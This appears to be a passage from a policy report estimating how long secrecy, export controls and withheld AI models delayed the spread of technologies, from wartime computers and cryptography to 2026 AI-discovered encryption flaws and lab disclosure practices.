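| A second party had it | Early 2023 (approved researchers) | Often within weeks (another American company, with its own model) |
| Widely available | By 8 March 2023, through the leak | About 4 months after release, as open-weight models |
| Delay, low | 0 years, if nobody outside the approved group could have used the weights sooner | 0 years, if paid access met every need |
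| Delay, central | Less than 0.1 years, if Meta could have published the weights when it first shared them | 0.3 years, if people could have used the weights on the day of release |
| Delay, high | 0.2 years, if Meta could have published them at the start of 2023 | 0.8 years, if the true gap is 10 months, as on some private tests |

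## How much delay each approach bought

The central estimates of delay run from zero to 15 years across the cases from Colossus to Claude Mythos Preview. The table gives lags and delays in years, with the low and high estimates in brackets. "So far" means others still lacked the technology in December 2026.

| Technology | Approach | Observed lag | Delay | How others got it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
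| Large electronic computers | Classification | 2 | 0.5 (0–2) | Rediscovery | Britain lost credit and influence |
| RSA-type encryption | Classification | 3.4 | 1 (0–3.4) | Rediscovery | GCHQ gave up patents and outside checking |
| Differential cryptanalysis | Classification and IBM's silence | 14–16 | 13 (8–16) | Rediscovery | Weak ciphers elsewhere, suspicion of DES |
| Academic cryptography | Secrecy orders, review of papers | Under 1 | 0 (0–1) | Publication | Conflict with researchers |
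| Strong encryption in ordinary software | Export control | 4 | 4 (1–8) | Foreign substitutes, then looser rules | Weak encryption at home, flaws that surfaced in 2015 |
| IBM-type mainframes, Soviet bloc | Export control | 7 | 2 (0–7) | Copying | Lost sales |
| Cray-class computers, India | Export control | 9 | 3 (1–6) | Substitution | A new competitor, less oversight |
| 100-petaflop computer, China | Export control | None (China was first) | 1 (0–3) | Substitution | Lost sales |
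| Chipmaking with EUV, China | Export control | 7 so far | 15 (8–25), a forecast | Not yet | A Chinese drive to replace foreign machines |
| Advanced AI chips, China | Export control | 2–3 | 3 (1–4) | Substitution, smuggling, renting | Nvidia's Chinese market |
| Leading AI models, China | Export control on chips | 0.6 | 0.3 (0–0.6) | Own development, distillation | Same as for chips |
| GPT-2, largest version | Withholding | 0.5 | 0.5 (0.3–0.7) | Copying from the paper | Less outside study |
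| GPT-3's equal at a rival | Withholding | 1.2 | 0.3 (0–1.2) | Own development | OpenAI published four months late |
| GPT-3's equal for outside researchers | Withholding | 2.6 | 1.9 (0–2.6) | Copying from the paper | Researchers had only paid access |
| o1's equal with open weights | Withholding | 0.3–0.7 | 0.2 (0–0.7) | Own development | Users saw only a summary of the reasoning |
| AlphaFold 3 for academics | Withholding | 0.5 | 0.3 (0–0.5) | Release | Limited use for six months |
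| Mythos Preview's equal at a rival | Withholding | 0.1–0.4 | 0 (0–0.4) | Own development | Many defenders had to wait |
| Mythos Preview's equal with open weights | Withholding | 0.7 so far | 0.2 (0–0.7) | Not clearly yet | Many defenders had to wait |
| LLaMA weights | Withholding | Up to 0.2 | Under 0.1 (0–0.2) | Leak | Meta lost control of the model |
| Equals of 2026's closed models with open weights | Withholding | 0.3 | 0.3 (0–0.8) | Own development, distillation | Spending on security |

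Some delays are longer than the lag. Export rules also discouraged American companies from building strong encryption. China's first advanced AI chips were too few to meet its needs.

The median delay is one year for classification, three years for export control and about four months for withholding an AI model. This ranking mostly reflects what each approach protects. Governments use export controls largely on machines that few companies can make, while AI companies withhold software that several rivals are already close to building. Cryptography allows a fairer comparison, because the United States tried to control both papers and products. Controlling papers caused almost no delay, while controlling products slowed the spread by about four years.

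The rows also measure delay for different groups. The 13-year delay for differential cryptanalysis, for example, applies to civilian researchers, not rival intelligence agencies.

When others had to build the technology or wait for cheaper hardware, secrecy typically caused a quarter to a third of the lag. This was true of electronic computers, RSA, Soviet mainframes, Indian supercomputers and GPT-3's rivals. When people could use the technology as soon as they had it, as with model weights or encryption software, secrecy caused most or all of the lag. These shares depend on the central estimates, which are judgements.

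### What explains the differences

Four things might explain why some lags were so much longer than others: how many capable teams were looking for the breakthrough, whether they knew it was possible, whether they needed rare equipment or tacit knowledge, and whether anyone would pay for the result.

| | Capable teams elsewhere | Knew it could be done | Rare equipment or skill | Commercial demand | Observed lag |
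|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large electronic computers | Several | Not for certain | Some | Little, but wartime money | 2 |
| RSA-type encryption | A few dozen people at most | The concept, from 1976 | None | Little | 3.4 |
| Differential cryptanalysis | A few dozen people at most | No | None | Little | 14–16 |
| Mainframes, Soviet bloc | One joint programme | Yes | A lot | Little | 7 |
| Chipmaking with EUV, China | One state programme | Yes | Extreme | Strong | 7 so far |
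| GPT-3's equal at a rival | A few large companies | Yes | Many chips, some skill | Growing | 1.2 |
| Mythos Preview's equal at a rival | Several large companies | Yes | Many chips, some skill | Strong | 0.1–0.4 |

The need for rare equipment and skill is the best guide to how long a lag lasts. Among technologies that others knew were possible, the two with the longest lags both needed a whole industry of suppliers. AI companies also need scarce equipment, but the leading ones already had it, so the scarcity held back outsiders and Chinese developers more than close rivals.

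Demand speeds the spread of a breakthrough mainly by bringing in more teams and money. This happened very quickly with AI models, but China does not yet have an EUV machine despite strong demand. Demand also affects how soon people use a method after they learn it. For example, it took years for customers to adopt public-key encryption.

Knowing that something is possible doesn't seem to be enough on its own, since Soviet engineers had IBM's manuals and still took seven years. Such knowledge matters more when only an idea is missing. No statistical test could properly separate these conditions, because there are so few cases and several of the conditions tend to occur together.

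### Why RSA came back sooner than differential cryptanalysis

RSA and differential cryptanalysis are useful to compare because three of the four conditions were nearly the same for both. The same small group of civilian cryptographers could have found either, neither required special equipment, and hardly anyone outside governments was paying for cryptography.

The cases differed mainly because the public knew about only one of the problems. After Diffie and Hellman described public-key encryption in June 1976, anyone who read their paper knew what to look for and could tell whether a proposed solution worked. The MIT group had a solution ten months later. In the other case, nobody had announced that a powerful general attack on ciphers existed.

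The design of DES probably helped keep differential cryptanalysis secret. DES was the obvious cipher for academics to attack, but IBM had strengthened it against the technique, so an early version of the attack would have given discouraging results. Progress came when researchers turned to FEAL, which had no such protection.

Luck could also account for much of the difference. If two secrets have the same constant chance of discovery each year, the probability that one lasts at least k times as long as the other is 2/(1 + k). Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret for 14 years until den Boer's attack, about four times as long as GCHQ's secret. A gap that large would occur by chance about 40% of the time. The probability falls to about 11% if the comparison instead uses the ten months the MIT group needed after the problem became public. The explanation above is plausible, but two cases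 are too few to prove it.

### Stealth aircraft

Stealth aircraft, which are hard to detect by radar, show how slowly a capability can spread even when its theory is public. The Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev found a better way to calculate how objects scatter radar waves and published it openly in Russian. A US Air Force programme translated the work, and American designers used it. Westwick (2021) adds in *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies* that the Soviets knew about the American stealth programme from the American trade press by 1975, within a year of the first concept studies.

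The Soviet Union therefore had the theory and knew that the Americans were pursuing it. It mainly lacked the practical means to apply the theory. Designers needed computers to calculate the radar reflections of a whole aircraft, and more computers to keep the resulting shapes stable in flight. Factory workers had to make panels to unprecedented tolerances. Some radar-absorbing materials changed with temperature, pressure and humidity. The Americans had been paying for research on radar scattering since the 1950s.

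Russia first flew a stealth fighter of its own in 2010 and China in 2011, almost 30 years after the American F-117 first flew in 1981. The collapse of the Soviet Union accounts for some of that gap, because it took away much of the money for new aircraft.

It is hard to say how much delay secrecy added. The United States classified the programme at the highest level in 1976 and did not disclose the F-117 until 1988, which may have protected manufacturing details useful to a rival. Leaked information was often useless. For example, published estimates of how strongly the B-2 bomber reflected radar differed by a factor of five million. But security added perhaps 15% to the cost of the B-2 and made it harder for designers to talk to the people building the aircraft. On the other hand, Westwick credits secrecy with speeding up the early work by keeping auditors away.

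### The secrets that were never lost

Historians can study a secret only after someone has revealed it. If an agency found a method in 1975 that nobody else has discovered, that method is missing from the table. So are methods that others discovered and also kept secret. Both omissions make secrecy look less effective than it is.

Recent cases have a further problem, because a secret that began in 2019 cannot yet have lasted more than seven years. Suppose secrets last 20 years on average and end at a constant rate. By 2026, only about 30% of the secrets that began in 2019 would have ended, after an average of 3.3 years. Someone who studied only those would think secrets last about a sixth as long as they do. The AI cases are less affected than this example suggests, since researchers can follow a model from the day a company announces it, whether or not anyone has matched it. But a training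 method that a company has never mentioned would be missing from the data.

Famous cases may also be unusual in the other direction. GCHQ's work is famous partly because academics rediscovered it and built an industry on it. Thousands of other secrets ended unnoticed because nobody else wanted them. The best way to check conclusions drawn from a few famous cases is to study large groups of secrets that someone recorded before knowing their outcomes.

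### Wartime patents

From July 1940 the US Patent Office could order an inventor to keep an invention secret if disclosing it might harm national defence. It issued about 11,200 of these orders during the war. Between 1942 and 1944 it issued them for about a quarter to a third of applications in the category covering computers and communications, which included radar. It lifted almost all of the remaining orders on 30 November 1945.

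*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross 2022) compares inventions whose time in secrecy differed mainly because their inventors had applied for patents in different years. A secrecy order on a patent application from 1940 or 1941 delayed the patent by about two and a half years, while an order on one from 1945 caused almost no delay. The paper compares secret patents with others from the same year and technical class, and excludes Manhattan Project patents, which stayed secret longer.

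To see whether the orders kept information out of print, Gross took 1,143 words that first appeared in the titles of wartime patents and counted how often they appeared in the text of other patents and in books that Google had scanned. One was "radar", which first appeared in the title of an application from March 1942. Nearly 100 of the words came from secret patents. Use of these words showed no unusual rise before 1945, but it jumped that year and stayed high for at least ten years. Words from applications that officials had considered for secrecy but left open showed no such jump in the books.

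This is good evidence that technical details stayed out of public view, but it doesn't show that enemies lacked them. Details of the Manhattan Project also stayed out of print while Soviet spies were taking thousands of pages of its documents. The patent orders may not be the only reason the details stayed hidden, because the government was also classifying its own wartime research.

Secrecy also held back later inventors. Among firms without government research contracts, later patents were nearly 15% more likely to cite a secret patent from 1945 than one from 1940, which had stayed secret for much longer. The difference came mostly from patents filed three or four years after the secret one, and then it faded. The first round of improvements was missing, but the ideas were not permanently lost. Gross found no such effect for firms with government research contracts, which could ask permission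 to share secret inventions.

Firms that received many secrecy orders were less likely to patent in the same field after the war, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest for small firms and for those without government contracts. Some may have kept inventing without applying for patents, but Gross thinks a cut in research in that field is more likely, because large firms can more easily rely on trade secrets and yet reacted less.

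### Secrecy orders since 1982

de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024), in *Do patents enable disclosure?*, found a larger loss under the peacetime law that replaced the wartime one. They identified 2,542 patents from 1982 to 2000 that had been under secrecy orders. Nobody can cite a patent while it is secret, so they looked one step further back, at the older patents on which the secret inventions had built. They compared these with similar older patents on which only public inventions had built. Both groups had received the same number of citations until the secrecy orders began.

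When an invention stayed secret for more than three years, its predecessor received about 1.35 fewer citations during that time than similar patents in the other group, a loss equal to 41% of the average across both groups. The loss was 45% when the count continued for five years after publication, so later inventors did not catch up. A different statistical method gave losses of 29% and 33%. Orders that lasted less than a year had no measurable effect, as one would expect, because the Patent Office usually took more than a year to publish a patent anyway.

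Citations are an imperfect measure of invention, and companies in sensitive fields may have stopped applying for patents. But the decline also appeared among companies that did no research for the Defense Department and so had less reason to expect a secrecy order.

The two studies suggest that the table understates the losses from secrecy, because a company's lost sales or an engineer's lost credit is easy to identify, while improvements that nobody made leave no record. The studies also suggest that secrecy that delays a rival can delay one's own researchers, especially those without access to the secret.

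### Stockpiled software flaws

Governments and companies sometimes find a software flaw and keep it secret so they can use it to break into computers. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) covers more than 200 working exploits for such flaws from 2002 to 2016. More than half of the flaws were still publicly unknown when the data ended, so the study includes secrets that had not yet come out, which most history books miss.

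The exploits had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years. A quarter lasted no more than about 1.5 years, and another quarter lasted more than 9.5. This fits fairly well with a simple model in which a secret has the same chance of ending each year. Under that model, with the same average, a quarter would end within 2 years and a quarter would last more than 9.6.

In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in the stockpile, and over the full 14 years they disclosed 40%. At a steady 5.7% a year, the average flaw would last about 17 years, much longer than the estimated 6.9. But the 5.7% is a median of yearly rates that varied widely, and the researchers based their lifespan estimates on only 127 of the exploits, so neither the rate nor the lifespan should be treated as a constant.

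Other evidence suggests that flaws stay secret for less time. *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017) found that 15% to 20% of flaws were found independently at least twice within a year. For the Android operating system, the figure reached 20% within 90 days. The paper's data included popular products, such as Android and Google's Chrome browser, in which many people were looking for flaws. Ablon and Bogart suggest that people who build exploits look for different flaws, and use different methods, than people who report flaws to the software's makers.

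In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Logan Brown, whose company sells such flaws, says their average life is closer to one year. Ablon and Bogart's data may partly explain the difference. Flaws bought from outside sellers, which somebody outside the buyer's organisation already knew about, lasted only 1.4 years on average.

Discoveries also come in clusters. *Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017) reports that Heartbleed, a serious flaw in a widely used encryption library, went unnoticed for years until two teams found it within days of each other. The average is therefore a poor predictor of how long any particular secret will last. A secret can last for years until new tools or new interest lead several people to discover it at around the same time.

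### Whether AI shortens the life of secrets

AI could act like a large increase in the number of capable teams. Software makers and researchers disclosed 5,045 flaws in January 2026 and 10,740 in August, according to Google figures that Greig (2026) reported in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) attributes part of the faster pace to AI.

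If people find twice as many flaws in the same software, each hidden flaw is about twice as likely to be found, so an average life of 6.9 years would fall to about 3.5. The real effect could be smaller, because AI also lets people search programs that nobody had examined closely before. The Google figures include all new disclosures and don't show how many of those flaws somebody was already keeping secret. A study like Ablon and Bogart's with data from 2026 would be much better evidence.

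AI is also starting to find new methods of attack. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that researchers using Mythos Preview found better attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, the cipher that replaced DES. Neither attack threatens systems in use. But an agency that discovered something like differential cryptanalysis today could not assume that only a few dozen outside academics were capable of finding it too.

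In October 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had solved an older puzzle from the NSA. In the late 1990s the agency had supplied the "seeds" for a set of elliptic curves, which now protect much of the internet's traffic. Each seed is a string of 160 bits that determines part of a curve. The NSA did not explain where the seeds came from, and as with DES, the lack of explanation led to decades of doubt. Some people suspected that the agency had chosen the seeds to produce curves it could break.

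According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), most people believed that Jerry Solinas, an NSA mathematician, had made the curve seeds from a joke such as "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Amateur investigators had tried to find the phrase. Claude found that the seeds came from a standard random number generator that the NSA had started with the current time. Valsorda (2026) confirmed this in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* by writing a separate program that used the same method. It remains unexplained why the method produces about twice as many acceptable seeds as the NSA published.

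The answer had never been hard to compute, because 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds and an ordinary computer can try every one as a starting time. People had looked in the wrong place because they trusted a false memory. AI can help in such cases by testing, with little effort, explanations that experts have dismissed or never considered.

The puzzle is only a weak test of whether AI can uncover guarded secrets. *A Good Day for Cryptography* (Robinson, 2026) reports that nobody could remember how the seeds had been made, so there was no secret left to protect. Claude could also check each guess immediately against the published seeds. A guess about a company's unpublished training method can't be checked that way, and testing it may require an expensive training run.

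AI will probably most shorten the time that secrets last when they can be found by searching and checked on a computer, such as software flaws, weaknesses in ciphers and some algorithms. It should have less effect on manufacturing secrets, because engineers who want to build an EUV machine still have to learn to polish its mirrors.

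## What AI laboratories publish, and when

To attract customers, AI companies advertise what each new model can do. They reveal much less about how they trained it, and what they disclose about its risks varies.

### What the laboratories disclose

*超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (许, 2026) describes a study in which John Ioannidis of Stanford University and colleagues examined 317 private AI companies worth more than $1 billion. More than half had never led a research paper. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees, but only eight had published five or more papers that the company led. The study left out blog posts and technical reports, which many AI companies now prefer to journals. AI companies publish few papers partly because they gain little from doing so. Google patented parts of the transformer design after describing it in 2017, but according to one researcher 许 quotes, nobody paid Google for it.

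Google DeepMind used to publish freely. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the *Financial Times* reported in April 2025, citing seven current and former staff, that the company had made it harder to publish. An extract on Slashdot says that "strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months before publication. One researcher said they could not imagine the company releasing the transformer paper today. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* cites researchers who said the company held back work that made its own models look weak or exposed flaws in OpenAI's.

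Companies usually describe a model's risks in a model card, a report on its tests and known limits. Google published a six-page card for Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks after releasing a public preview. Fortune (2025) reported that British lawmakers called the delay "a troubling breach of trust" and complained that the card contained nothing substantial about outside testing.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything relevant to safety. Some of this information could help malicious users, and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. The two motives are hard to tell apart from outside because they often lead a company to withhold the same information.

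### When publishing helps attackers more than defenders

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out a way to judge whether publishing research does more to help people misuse it or to help others prevent misuse.

Attackers gain little from a paper if they would have discovered its contents anyway, or if they lack the skill and money to use it. The people who gain most can apply the knowledge but could not have found it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this a "Goldilocks zone". Who falls into it depends on what a laboratory releases. A new idea helps strong teams that had narrowly missed it. Code helps weaker teams, because strong ones can write their own from the paper. GPT-3's training code, for example, would have saved much more time for EleutherAI than for the more experienced Meta. Weights help people who cannot afford to train a model.

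Whether defenders gain also depends on what they already know and can use, how many people will work on a remedy, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

These conditions favour publishing software flaws once the maker has had time to prepare a fix. Programmers can often write one within weeks, and many programs update themselves. Attackers might well have found the flaw anyway. Physical locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. Publishing uranium enrichment research in the 1960s would have helped states build bombs without helping anyone defend against them.

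Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers against borrowing the rules of software security, because AI misuse often exploits social habits, which nobody can patch. Criminals have used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the phone. People could stop trusting familiar voices, but that would make ordinary life harder. Software that detects AI output helps only partly. When the developers of Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, removed the articles their detector could spot, the rest were harder to detect unless the developers retrained it. Large technology companies, which have to build many of the defences, may make the relevant discoveries on their own. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases. They did not consider the wider benefits of open science, which could still outweigh that harm.

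Their argument predates AI models that could find and exploit software flaws on a large scale. The comparison with software security fits those models better, but maintainers cannot fix flaws as fast as the models find them.

Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to ask what rule the whole field should follow, and to set aside the common defence that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Their approach helps in choosing a common rule, since otherwise every laboratory could excuse itself by pointing to the others. But it is a poor way to estimate how long secrecy delays the spread of a breakthrough, because a laboratory that holds back alone may not delay it at all.

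### Google's hidden quantum circuits

In 2026 Google tested whether a company can prove a result while hiding the method. The result concerned elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin and much internet traffic. Nobody has built a quantum computer large enough to break it, so researchers design the circuit, or sequence of operations, that such a machine would run. They measure the resources it needs mainly in logical qubits, the machine's error-corrected units of memory, and Toffoli gates, the operations that take up most of the running time.

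Around mid-2025, Craig Gidney of Google found a way to carry out quantum attacks on encryption with a tenth of the resources. He had published similar improvements before, because defenders need to know what resources an attack requires to decide how soon to replace their encryption. This time, he writes in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026), he met objections that quantum computers might arrive before some companies had switched, in which case publishing could help attackers more than defenders. The compromise was to publish the resources required with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

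In a simple example, you have a red ball and a green ball that a colour-blind friend thinks are identical. The friend holds them behind their back, secretly decides whether to swap them, and shows them to you. You say whether they were swapped. If you could not see a difference, you would guess right half the time, so the chance of being right 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the friend knows that the balls differ but still doesn't know which one is red.

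Google announced its result on 31 March 2026. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) described two circuits, one with fewer than 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other with fewer than 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million. They estimated that either could run in a few minutes on a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, about a twentieth of the number previously thought necessary. They had discussed the disclosure with the US government. They also wanted proof because unfounded claims about quantum attacks could themselves damage confidence in a cryptocurrency.

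Google's zero-knowledge proof was only as reliable as the software that produced it. About two weeks later, the security company Trail of Bits used bugs in that software to forge a proof of a better result than Google's (*We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, 2026). *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that the forgery claimed a circuit with no Toffoli gates. Google fixed the bugs, which did not affect its scientific claims.

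The secret lasted two months. On 1 June, André Schrottenloher of the French research institute Inria published circuits of similar size. His smaller circuit for one step, which the full attack repeats 28 times, needed 1,192 qubits and about 2.4 million gates, while Google's needed 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million gates. Schrottenloher had found the main idea in an October 2025 paper by Google's own researchers about a different quantum algorithm. That paper described a more efficient way to multiply, and multiplication uses the most resources of any part of the attack.

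Gidney had not expected the secret to survive the year. He thinks announcing a solution while hiding it would fail even without such a clue, and concluded, "We should just publish openly." The announcement attracts people to the problem, and quantum computing is such a small field that the number working on one question could easily grow a hundredfold. A solution is also easier to find once people know it exists, and criminals or spies learn from the announcement whom to threaten.

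One case is weak evidence for such a general rule. Schrottenloher was already among the leading specialists, and had recently co-written a paper on an attack that needed about as few qubits but roughly a thousand times as many gates. A secret that did not depend on a published technique might have lasted longer. Still, hiding the circuits delayed other researchers by at most two months, and it delayed no actual attack because nobody had a computer that could run one. Google's earlier silence lasted about nine months, although Gidney says he often takes months to write up a result.

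### The cryptographic flaws of 2026

In the summer of 2026, at least three AI companies began telling the US government about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google thought they could plausibly break the encryption with enough computing power, though they had not done so. The government asked them to pause the work, partly because officials feared that China could steal it, and the public heard nothing for months.

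The NSA and two other federal bodies issued a warning on 2 December. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that researchers at each company had separately found encryption weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had consulted officials about what to disclose and when. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026), they named no algorithm and would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries.

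Secrecy can delay the spread of a breakthrough longer than any other approach if nobody else is looking for it. The NSA and IBM kept differential cryptanalysis from civilian researchers for over a decade. But two companies found these weaknesses within months of each other, and others are not far behind. Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, cites experts who put the best Chinese models about 90 days behind American ones, while Epoch AI puts the average gap since 2023 at seven months. By either estimate, continued secrecy would probably have delayed the spread by months rather than years.

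Losing those months would have harmed defenders. The remedy, post-quantum encryption, already exists. It relies on different mathematics, and the weaknesses do not affect it. Organisations need years to install it, but they can do so without knowing how the attack works. Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own switch forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. Other organisations could not make the same decision until December because nobody had told them of the danger.

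The announcement also had drawbacks. By recommending post-quantum encryption as the remedy, the companies hinted that the weaknesses lie in the older methods it replaces, so rivals could tell roughly where to look. Outsiders had no way to judge how serious the danger was. The three federal bodies said there was no immediate and widespread threat, while the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Bitcoin lost more than a fifth of its value. A proof like Google's might have settled some of the doubt, if the companies had a result definite enough to prove.

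The NSA is considering stricter controls. Wheatley, citing Reuters, reports that the agency wants researchers to hold security clearances for such work and to see new code-breaking discoveries first. Clearances would probably exclude the companies' foreign staff, in some cases from research they had started. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, objected that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math."

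Giving the US government a right to see discoveries first might delay their spread more than the NSA's review of papers did in the 1980s. A few companies now do much of the relevant research and hold the strongest models, and they can report a finding to the government before anyone else outside the company has seen it. But American rules would not bind a Chinese laboratory that made the same discovery.

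### What each option could buy

A fixed embargo delays others only until somebody else finds and publishes the same thing. Suppose rivals have a constant chance of doing so, and would need W months on average. An embargo of T months then delays the spread of the method by an average of

W × (1 − e^(−T/W)) months

If rivals need five years on average to reach a result themselves, a six-month embargo delays them by an average of 5.7 months. If they need six months, it delays them by 3.8 months, and if they need one month, by about one month. An embargo like DeepMind's may therefore be worthwhile for a company, but it adds little to public safety unless defenders use the time. Embargoes on software flaws often last about a month, and one of the students who copied GPT-2 cited this when he criticised OpenAI for waiting longer.

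Giving defenders early access to a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, makes better use of the time, but their head start lasts only until a rival has a comparable model.

| Option | Delay it could buy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full publication | None, apart from the time others need to apply the work | Attackers get it as soon as defenders, and nobody can take it back |
| Six-month embargo | Up to 6 months, or about 4 if rivals would need 6 on average | Defenders and scientists wait as well |
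| Early access for defenders | From nothing to several months, depending on how close rivals are | A company decides who is protected first |
| Announcing the result, hiding the method | About 2 months for Google's circuits and probably for o1; longer when the secret is a model's weights | Rivals learn where to look, and outsiders may be unable to check the claim |
| Silence | Months if other laboratories are close, years if nobody is looking | Defenders do not know that they need to act |

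Early access is best when selected defenders can repair the problem within a few months. When millions of organisations have to act and already have a remedy, as with the cryptographic flaws, a laboratory should announce the danger promptly and withhold the method. It should stay silent only for the short time it needs to prepare that warning. Full publication should remain normal for research that has no serious potential for misuse, and for most safety methods.

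### What closure costs

Scientists can draw fewer conclusions from a model when its developer withholds the weights. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) identifies three obstacles.

Companies change their models, sometimes without notice. On one test of recognising prime numbers, scores for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by up to 60% between their March and June 2023 versions. OpenAI has since withdrawn both GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can repeat the experiment with them.

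A commercial chatbot also contains more than a language model. It may have hidden instructions, filters, a search engine or a calculator, so a researcher who sees a good answer cannot tell which part produced it.

Users usually see only the text a model produces. A doctor who wanted to know how confident a model was in a diagnosis would need the probabilities it assigned to different answers. Asking the model to state its confidence is a poor substitute, because a language model has no access to those probabilities. Researchers who study a model's internal workings need the weights, and sometimes the training data or code as well.

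Independent researchers can still do some useful work with closed models. A single example can show that a model is able to do something, and researchers can check a proof or a program no matter what produced it. They can do much more with open weights, but the best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, so the most thorough independent research tends to be on models that are no longer the most capable.

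Secrecy can also keep safety knowledge from the companies that need it. If DeepMind did hold back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, and did not report them privately, OpenAI had less chance to fix them. A training method that makes a model both safer and more useful is a commercial advantage, so its inventor has a reason to keep it secret. Delaying publication is then harmful, because rivals go on releasing models without the improvement.

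### What inspectors can see

Anthropic lets outside inspectors examine material it withholds from the public. In October 2026 it gave a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators use company equipment and work in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require them to remove certain sensitive details.

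These removals can be extensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers advance faster. METR was allowed to say where removals mattered, and it listed important evidence it could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but cannot check the reasoning. Much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outside experts might have read it differently.

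METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) omitted less. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR said the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted. The October assessment may have omitted more because the pace of a company's research is closer to its trade secrets. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

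Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and too little independence to be a real check, and that Anthropic could withdraw its access at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the final terms, but the point about withdrawing access remains serious as long as access depends on the consent of the company, which could then dismiss its reviewer in a way that a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisors.

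Anthropic concedes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to pay for them. Even with good standards, evaluators would mainly help hold companies to account. They could not share a company's useful safety methods with a rival without its permission, or replace the many scientists who would test a model if they had its weights.

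The US government also inspects models, but the public learns even less about the results. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than people realise, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. The administration has not explained why it keeps these reviews secret.
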